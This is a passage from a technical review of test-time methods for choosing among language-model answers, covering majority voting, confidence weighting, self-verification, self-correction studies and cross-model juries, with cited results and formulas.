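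The index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong samples, and a reasoning model has fewer of those. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 such problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off, and the 25 may be the hardest. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left, with a median of 0.124. Several of the nine differences are too uncertain to be convincing on their own, so the evidence is mainly that all nine are increases.

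Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on MATH-500, from 522 to 339 for the 8B model. This is weaker support than it appears, because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers even if its remaining errors are just as scattered.

Li and Li's result about merging wrong answers implies that more repetitive errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes errors rarer. Althoubi counted the problems on which three or fewer of the eight samples were right, where a vote is most likely to fail. Across the ten comparisons, these problems made up an average of 36.9% of the total with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a 2.7-fold reduction. On GPQA Diamond the reduction was only about 1.4-fold.

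The two effects nearly cancel on MATH-500. Moving from one sample to an eight-sample vote added an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning configurations and 3.5 for the four others, but the reasoning configurations had much less room to improve. Both groups closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score (0.250 with reasoning and 0.249 without). Pooled over the other four benchmarks, the shares were less balanced, at 0.163 with reasoning and 0.091 without.

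To isolate the effect of repeated errors, Althoubi looked only at problems where one to three of the eight samples were right. Voting chose the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The collision index predicts a difference in this direction, but this one could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.10$), partly because few problems meet this condition when models are accurate.

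### Deciding when to vote

If voting helps on some problems and hurts on others, an obvious fix is to vote only where it helps. Bahuguna calculated what a perfect rule could achieve by using the labels to choose the best number of samples for each problem, from 1 to 64. Accuracy would be 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama, well above the 0.369 and 0.313 from always voting. These estimates are probably several points too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose each number and to score that choice.

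To see how much of this a rule can recover without labels, Bahuguna first tried an agreement gate, which draws eight samples and returns the most common answer if at least six agree. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64 samples. The gate's accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64. Other thresholds and an initial draw of four samples did no better.

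The gate's design makes this result nearly inevitable. When six of the first eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, and when they don't, the gate runs that vote anyway. Early agreement can only predict which answer will win the vote, and on a misaligned question that answer is wrong. The gate does save computation, averaging 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

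An entropy gate uses the model's uncertainty about individual tokens to decide whether to accept an answer. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. The gate draws four samples, averages the entropy over all their tokens, and accepts the leading answer if the average is low. On the 151 test problems, it scored 0.318 for Qwen, no better than a single sample or a full vote, and 0.305 for Llama, the same as the full vote. Bahuguna had chosen the thresholds on these same problems, which should have favored the gate.

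The averaging explains much of the failure, because it made the gate measure how predictable the prose was. Qwen's chains were about 600 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer. Leaving out the answer token changed the average entropy of a chain from 0.2232 to 0.2237.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Another repair keeps the vote but gives some samples more influence. If sample $i$ has weight $w_i$, the selector returns

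$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{x} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), which Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2025, weights each sample's vote by a measure of the model's confidence in that sample. A related method, DeepConf, discards low-confidence samples.

Suppose a wrong answer has five of eight votes and the right one has three. In a weighted vote, the right answer wins only if its samples have, on average, more than 5/3 the weight of the others. A confidence score that reflects only how hard the question is can't change the outcome, because it gives every sample the same weight, as in a plain vote.

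Bahuguna's measurements show how a score can fail this requirement. For each Qwen sample, Bahuguna compared the probability of the answer letter it gave with that of the next most likely letter. Across all questions, the gap between their log probabilities exceeded 10 (natural log) for 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, so it carried a little information. But the gap did not differ detectably between right and wrong samples of the same question. Even in samples whose answer differed from the most common one, the letter given was typically more than 700 million times as likely as the next.

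A plausible reason is that an option already appears in the chain of thought before the model answers. The model then mostly copies that option, so the answer token has a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

As Bahuguna acknowledges, the confidence measures that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested did distinguish right from wrong samples within a question, so the failure of one measure does not show that the method fails in general. Althoubi's broader experiment compared plain voting with seven ways of weighting the votes, across eight model configurations and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, the length of the chain and the model's own assessment of its answer, or from a learned combination of six signals.

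None of the 280 methods beat plain voting by a statistically significant amount after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because about 14 of 280 useless methods would pass an uncorrected 5% test by luck. Only five of the methods tested passed even without the correction.

This is good evidence that weighting votes by confidence makes little difference with eight samples, but weak evidence that confidence contains no useful information. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of decisions, which left an average of fewer than four disagreements per combination. With so few disagreements, hardly any combination could have passed the corrected test. When the two votes disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, but they disagreed too rarely for this small advantage to have much effect.

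Althoubi tested only weighting. A method like DeepConf, which removes samples, could behave differently, especially with hundreds of samples to choose from. If there are only eight samples, removing half leaves four votes.

A signal's meaning can also change with the model's mode. In Althoubi's learned combination for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer tokens counted in favor of a sample when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. This reversal did not occur with the 32B model. A weighting rule tuned on one model therefore needs new labelled data before it is used on another.

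The chain itself may carry some information about whether its answer is correct. Bahuguna cites an experiment by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut off reasoning models' chains partway and had the models rewrite the rest. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did, in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Given one right and one wrong chain for the same problem, this test would rank the right one higher between 54% and 80% of the time, depending on the combination. The test requires extra sampling, whereas the model produces token probabilities along with the answer.

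### What high agreement is worth

People also use agreement to measure confidence, automatically accepting an answer when nearly all samples match. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this use with 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected the samples by running assigned questions 50 times each.

In 77% of question runs on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement runs, only about four percentage points below the 52% error rate across all runs. Agreement was a better guide to accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong.

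The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison under fixed conditions, with 48 questions and 20 samples each, and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate. A few questions may also have faulty labels, which would cause some consistent, correct answers to be marked wrong.

A small test on newer Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples per question, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test is too small to rank the two models with confidence, but both made many errors on which most of their samples agreed.

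Part of the agreement among answers to multiple-choice questions reflects an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and ran them again. Majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although the confidence intervals overlap. The majority chose the same content under every ordering on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also picked option D too rarely, whatever it contained.

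Running the question 50 times with the options in one order can't reveal this bias, because it affects every sample alike. Using a different order for each sample would spread votes based on position across different answers, while votes based on content would stay on the same one. Li and Li used the same principle to improve voting on a sorting task by rearranging the inputs.

Position bias can also affect what a model reads. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) tested eight models on summarizing long documents and answering questions about them. Combining eight samples did not significantly improve on a single greedy answer in 53 of 56 model-test pairings. Most of these tests provide little evidence about voting, because GPT-4o picked the best response instead of counting answers. On QuALITY, the one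 multiple-choice test that used an ordinary vote, none of the eight models improved significantly and some got worse.

Byerly and Khashabi hid the one useful document among up to 29 others and asked the models to identify it. With 30 documents and the useful one at the end, in nearly 60% of cases none of the eight samples found it. They describe voting as amplifying position bias, but in these cases the problem is coverage, because no selection method can pick a document that every sample missed. Reordering the documents for each sample, or splitting them into smaller groups, gives the model another chance to find it.

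The extreme case is an error that appears in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on which 15 samples all agreed in meaning with the greedy answer and were all wrong. Such errors were as common in larger models as in smaller ones, or more common. Four kinds of error detector had trouble with them, including semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples vary in meaning. According to the figures that Althoubi quotes, semantic entropy rated a random inconsistent error as more suspicious than a random right answer 88% of the time, but for errors repeated in every sample it did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Tan and colleagues improved detection by using a second model, which may not share the mistake.

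Stronger models make fewer errors, but many of their remaining errors are consistent. Bahuguna summarizes a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who reworded financial questions without changing their meaning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about nine times out of ten. In 60% of the errors, the model's answers agreed at least 80% of the time across the variants, and most of those errors were identical in every variant.

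Agreement can still be a useful signal despite these figures. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and 60% of its errors are consistent. Consistent errors then make up 6% of all questions, and if nearly all of its right answers are consistent too, only about 6% of its consistent answers are wrong. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, 48% of consistent answers were wrong. How far to trust a unanimous result therefore depends on how often the model is right on that kind of question, and measuring that requires labels.

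Disagreement is easier to use than agreement, because if the samples split, at least some of them are wrong and the question is worth a better check. Agreement can still show when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped once the samples agreed used 60% fewer of them with no change in the error rate, since the remaining samples would not have changed the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

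### Whether voting favors better reasoning

A vote can return the right answer even when the reasoning behind it is poor. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) examines whether voting is related to faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps helped produce the answer. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples. For each chain, Mehta also asked the model for an answer without any steps. The chain scored 1 if its answer differed from that one and 0 if the two matched, on the theory that reasoning that doesn't change the answer may not have helped produce it.

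Claude Opus 4.5 had an average score of 0.270 with one sample, 0.891 with five and 0.661 with twenty, while GPT-5.2 stayed near 0.5 throughout. Mehta concludes that repeated sampling makes Claude's reasoning more faithful, but takes the fall in its accuracy from 78% to 74.3% as a sign that repeated sampling also leads it to overthink.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. The score is an average over individual samples, which the model writes independently. Drawing twenty samples instead of one should make the average more precise, but not systematically higher or lower, so a jump from 0.270 to 0.891 suggests a fault in the measurement. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with 100 problems, and the fall from 78% is not statistically significant. GPT-5.2's single-sample accuracy of 78% is surprisingly low, given that GPT-4 had scored 92% on this benchmark long before. The limit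 of 1,024 tokens per chain, or the script that extracted the answers, may have caused some correct solutions to be counted as errors.

The score is a doubtful measure of good reasoning, because a chain scores 1 if it leads the model to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, and 0 if it works carefully through a sum the model could also do without a chain. A fairer test of voting would keep the number of samples fixed and check each step for errors, comparing chains that support the winning answer with chains that support other answers.

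## Asking a model to check its own answers

Self-verification, unlike voting, uses the written solutions, so it can select a correct answer that appears in only one sample.

### How a model checks an answer

The simplest method is to give the model the question and one candidate solution and ask whether the solution is correct. Because the reply is sampled at random, a program can ask many times and use the fraction of "correct" replies as the candidate's score. The selector then returns the candidate with the highest score.

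A backward check starts from the answer and works back to a condition in the question. In the cyclist problem, the trip is 60 miles, the cyclist stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. To check the answer 25, a program hides the 15 and tells the model that the stops are 25 miles apart. The model calculates that the second stop is 60 − 20 − 25 = 15 miles before the end, which matches the hidden number. The wrong answer 40 gives 0, so it fails. Weng and colleagues proposed this method in 2023. It is good at catching answers calculated without one of the conditions, as 40 was here, because the hidden number can't be recovered from them.

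An answer can meet every condition and still be incomplete. If a problem asks for all the solutions of an equation, a single solution passes when substituted back. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a forward check, which goes through the solution's main claims in order and tests whether each follows from the problem and the earlier claims. The system accepts an answer only when the same version has passed both checks, so every revision has to pass both again. Averaged over 170 competition problems and seven model settings, it scored 13.5 percentage points higher than the best published method tested. Part of that gain may come from the external software that does exact algebra and tests the constraints. The comparison also limited checking rounds rather than model calls, and a BiVerify round can take several calls.

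In a comparison, the model receives two candidate solutions and must pick the correct one. The point where they diverge is a clue to where the mistake is, which helps because models often miss an error in a solution but can identify it when given its location.

Finally, the model can write down any problems it finds in its answer, then answer the question again with that critique in the prompt. This can produce a right answer that was not among the samples, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

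### Whether checking is easier than solving

Self-verification can only help if a model is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. For some tasks there is good reason to expect this, because checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division means testing 23 primes, up to 83. Checking the proposed factorization 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, which a model may get right even if it could not have found the factors.

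A model that has learned a fact wrongly, such as the year of a treaty, has no such shortcut for checking it and will tend to approve the same wrong year.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the gap between producing and verifying facts by training eight open models on ordinary sentences that stated invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them, and further training on unrelated material damaged recognition less than production. But when the researchers rewrote the sentences to give new answers, without stating that the old ones were now false, the models produced the new answers and still accepted the old ones.

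Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model. It was right about 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. However, the experimenters supplied these wrong scores. A model may have more trouble rejecting its own wrong answer, because it already rated that answer as likely.

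### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose 20% of a model's samples are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If only 2% of samples are right, the same verifier accepts 18 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted answers are right.

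The general rule is easiest to see with odds. If $p$ is the probability that a sample is right, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

On both questions, this verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine. On the harder question those odds start at 1 to 49, so they would have to be multiplied by 441 for 90% of accepted answers to be right. To do that, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers could accept only about 0.2% of wrong ones.

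Drawing samples until one passes does not raise these percentages, because each new sample faces the same odds. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of returning a right answer when a system draws $N$ samples and picks at random among those the verifier accepts:

$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that any one sample passes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one passes, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the 69% or 16% from before, and it does not depend on $N$. On the harder question, 100 samples include a right answer 87% of the time, yet the system returns one only 16% of the time.

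A wrong answer that passes one check tends to pass the next, so checking again helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent. With independent verdicts, a second pass would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the chance that the answer is right from 16% to 62%. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500 that Llama-3.1-70B had written. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one changed final accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers passed most of the judges, nine verdicts added 4.8 points when there were 64 samples to choose from.

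Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using short coding tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models wrote solutions to each task until one passed the benchmark's own tests, and a much larger set of tests then showed whether that solution was correct. Among the programs that passed the first tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts.

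Over a whole benchmark, the share of accepted answers that are right can fall as the number of attempts rises. Suppose half the problems have a 20% success rate and half a 2% rate, with the same verifier as before. After one attempt at each, 53% of accepted answers are right. With unlimited attempts, every problem gets an accepted answer, including all the hard ones, and the share falls to 42%. The system solves far more problems but also returns many more wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation.

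Iyengar adds that stronger models' wrong programs are harder to catch. HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result of Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model also writes far fewer wrong programs. If the tests accept every correct program, 97% of the accepted programs would be correct for a model that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs accepted, compared with 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% accepted.

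### Early experiments on self-correction

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the reported gain to the use of known correct answers. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and stopped the review once they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

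Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that help. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. They tested it on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, no labels | Labels stop the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
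| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without labels, accuracy fell in every case. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes made right answers wrong more often than they made wrong answers right. With labels, guessing could produce most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a program that was told when it was wrong and then guessed among the remaining options would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, barely less than GPT-3.5 achieved by reviewing its answers.

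A second source of apparent gains was a weak first prompt. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write text using a given list of concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, self-correction lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose puzzles that a simple program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Graph coloring requires giving connected points different colors. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each. Either GPT-4 or an exact checker judged each answer, and GPT-4 tried again if the answer was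 rejected. In another condition, GPT-4 got no feedback and drew up to 15 fresh samples, stopping if the checker accepted one. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, yes/no feedback | Exact checker, fresh samples | Vote over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 42 |
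| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The main problem was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colorings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, then replaced them with worse ones. Its verdicts on colorings were correct 72% of the time, but rejecting every coloring would have scored 76%. A program can check a coloring in a few lines of code, so a task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. Self-checking did help on ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones.

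Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly mattered and most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound checker. The results on three of the puzzles fit this conclusion. On Blocksworld, however, telling GPT-4 about the first faulty step raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% from 15 fresh samples. GPT-4 could evidently use specific, accurate criticism on that puzzle.

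### Scaling up the checking

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old and collected few verdicts on each answer. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tried far more checking with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The model wrote 200 solutions to each question and judged each solution up to 50 times, for up to 10,000 verdicts per question. When several solutions scored within 0.05 of the best, the model compared them in pairs. The method used no extra training, labels or second model.

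Self-verification beat voting over the same number of samples on all four benchmarks. On 15 AIME problems, a single sample solved one, voting solved four and self-verification solved eight. On 140 reasoning problems from the LiveBench collection, a single sample solved 63, voting 75 and self-verification 97. On 500 MATH problems, where voting already did well, self-verification solved 467 and voting 460. Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME set is small.

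On one AIME problem, a verifier found a right answer that a vote would have missed. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the wrong answer 1 and only one gave the right answer, 601. The model scored the solution that answered 601 at 0.98 and those that answered 1 at 0.36. Ranking the solutions by score was essential, because a rule that accepted anything above 0.5 would also have passed 25 wrong ones. Eleven of these answered 6 and scored 0.76, and fourteen answered 0 and scored 0.52.

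Since the same model wrote and judged every solution, the useful information must have been in the solutions themselves. Zhao and colleagues found support for this on questions with at least one correct sample, where accuracy rose with more samples even though there were more wrong solutions to reject. They attribute the rise to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also carefully argued, and therefore easier to recognize as correct. They also had the model rewrite solutions as formal lemmas and proofs before judging them, since an ordinary chain of thought is harder to check.

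### Training a model to check

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used problems with known answers to train small models to judge their own solutions. A Qwen2.5 model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. The model then judged these solutions and earned a reward for agreeing with the marks. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

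The resulting models also solved problems about as well as models trained directly on solving them. Across six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.4% after training on checking and 38.9% after training on solving. Its solutions were about a quarter as long when it was trained on checking. Both kinds of training used the same labels, so these gains did not come from self-checking alone.

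Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions written by another model. Training on checking raised the accuracy of the smallest model's verdicts from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training on solving raised it only to 46.0%. They conclude that learning to solve does not teach a model to check. Their largest model is an exception. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.5% after training on checking and to 68.8% after training on solving. When they combined the verdicts of the smallest model, trained on checking, with a vote over its samples, accuracy on MATH-500 rose modestly, from 55.2% to 56.4%.

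Final answers can't serve as labels for proofs, because the argument itself has to be judged. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, their paper on DeepSeek's proof-writing model, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from human scores instead. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But the verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. So the mathematicians also scored the verifier's critiques, and a second model learned from those scores to check whether the reported flaws were real. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques, as rated by that second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

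The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer. At first, the writer tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed this by having the writer assess each proof and basing 24% of the reward on the assessment. A worthless proof gets no reward if the writer rates it perfect, but it can still get 0.24 if the writer rates it a failure and describes the flaws accurately. The full reward of 1 requires a sound proof and an accurate assessment.

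In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the proof was labeled correct if no examination found a flaw that held up on review. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgment. Still, if every examination missed a flaw, the flawed proof would enter the training data labeled as correct, much as a vote picks a wrong answer when too many of the samples share the same error.

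The final model both wrote and judged proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. According to human expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually found real flaws in its own proofs. This is much stronger evidence for self-verification than anything from 2023, but the model learned to check proofs through training that started with expert scores.

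### Checking one step at a time

A judge reading a whole solution can miss an unstated assumption. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to expose such assumptions without any training. A model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what has been established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. If a solution divides by a quantity that might be zero, the claim that it isn't zero has to appear as a separate change with its own justification. Models with separate instructions then judge each step.

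To test the format, Saldivar and Slivinski used 95 machine-written proofs with one planted error each, so the judge was not checking its own work. GPT-5.5 caught 94.7% of the errors when it judged the proofs step by step and 83.2% when it judged each proof as a whole. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where it caught 29 of 32 step by step and 20 of 32 when judging whole proofs. It caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors either way. These results fit the explanation that the format works by making assumptions visible, since a wrong sum is already visible in ordinary text.

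Theoria lost this advantage on real solutions. It approved 105 answers to 185 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 91.4% of those matched the answer key. When the experimenters instead had a model score whole solutions and kept the top 105, 92.4% matched with Claude Opus and 93.3% with GPT-5.5. But the methods made different mistakes, and of the 77 answers that both Theoria and Claude Opus approved, 74 were right.

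Much of that precision came from the solver, which could search the web and was right on 83.8% of the questions before any checking. Theoria approved about 63% of the solver's right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, so approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 2.3. If those rates held for a solver that was right only 20% of the time, about 37% of the approved answers would be right.

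## Agreement between independently trained models

A model's misconceptions can keep it from catching its own mistakes, but other models may not share them. In cross-model consensus, several models each solve the problem once, independently, and a program returns the most common final answer. Suppose one model usually leaves out the last 15 miles in the cyclist problem and answers 40. Taking more samples from that model only increases 40's majority, but if two other models both calculate 25, then 25 wins two to one. The counting rule is the same as in self-consistency, so any improvement must come from differences between the models.

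In a panel of judges, by contrast, the models read an answer and rate it, so a fluent but faulty solution can affect their verdicts. (rStar, a tree-search method, is in between: a second model completes a partly hidden solution by the first.)

In a debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, which can reduce disagreement without reducing error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave teams of small open models questions whose answers can only be estimated. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error that a model's answers to a question had in common. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation, using a model of debate in which an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average from round to round,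 so most of the gain comes from the vote. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among models that worked separately.

### A jury of models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested agreement between models as a way to choose among candidate solutions. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, wrote twelve candidates for each problem in seven benchmarks. Three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem once each, and Liu chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most of their answers. For comparison, Liu also chose candidates by a vote among the twelve and by Qwen's rating of each from 0 to 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems, and MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects.

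| Benchmark | Vote over candidates | Self-scoring | Cross-model agreement | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

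On AIME 2024, the jury picked a correct answer for all 17 problems that had one among the candidates, while voting did so for 11. On GPQA, the jury achieved only 13% of the improvement over voting that a perfect selector would have achieved. Self-scoring did poorly throughout, but it used only one rating per candidate, which is a weak form of self-checking.

Liu also compared the jury with four trained scorers: two process reward models, a reward model that scores whole solutions, and a model that writes a critique before its verdict. On MATH-500, the four scored between 92.8% and 95.6%, against 96.6% for the jury. The jury's lead over the best of them, AceMath-72B, could be due to chance, and the two tied on AIME 2024. On GPQA, all four did worse than a plain vote, scoring between 26.8% and 32.3%, probably because they were trained mostly on mathematics.

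The trained scorers read the candidates' full solutions, while the jury used only final answers. But the jury had solved the problems itself, so it could contribute knowledge that neither Qwen nor the scorers had.

### Different errors or better solvers

Liu attributes the jury's success to models making different errors. The correlation between two models' errors is 1 if they always fail on the same problems and 0 if their failures are unrelated. It averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families.

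The benefit of using models from several families instead of one is less certain than it appears from these averages. On GSM8K, GPQA and AIME 2025, errors were slightly more correlated across families than within the Qwen family. The cross-family average is lower because of MATH-500 and especially AIME 2024, where the correlation was 0.66 within the Qwen family and 0.41 across families.

AIME 2024 is also where the jury had much stronger solvers than Qwen. DeepSeek's own vote over twelve samples scored 63.3%, compared with 36.7% for Qwen's vote and 56.7% for the jury, which was limited by Qwen's candidates. A user with access to both models would have done better using DeepSeek alone. On GPQA, where the jury gained little, DeepSeek's vote scored 28.8% and Qwen's 33.3%.

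The same problem affects Liu's claim that more models beat more samples. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, with one attempt each, their vote scored 70.0%, while Qwen reached 43.3% with 32 samples. But Qwen is a poor choice of single model for this test. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's score to 77%, while removing either Claude or Kimi lowered it.

A fairer test holds the members' accuracy fixed. Liu compared panels of distinct models with panels made by resampling each of those models in turn, and averaged the results. On AIME 2024, the distinct models scored 13.3 points higher with two votes, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. Two votes either agree or tie, so if ties are broken at random, a two-vote panel is exactly as accurate as its average member, however correlated the members' answers are. The 13.3-point gain must therefore come from the tie-breaking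 rule or from an imperfect match in accuracy, and the same cause may have inflated the larger panels' gains.

On AIME 2025 and GPQA, with panels that Liu calls "frontier-equal", the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points. Liu's explanation is that equally strong members have little left to gain from each other's different errors. In a separate test, the full 20-point gain on AIME 2024 remained when the jury was replaced with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Qwen still wrote the candidates, so that test again measures how much strong models can help a weaker one.

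### The errors that agreement can't catch

Liu calls the rate at which all members give the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, and derives a formula for it. Each problem has a difficulty, drawn from a distribution that gives the members average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$. A model that errs gives one particular popular wrong answer with probability $s$, and otherwise a wrong answer that nobody else gives. For $M$ models,

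$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

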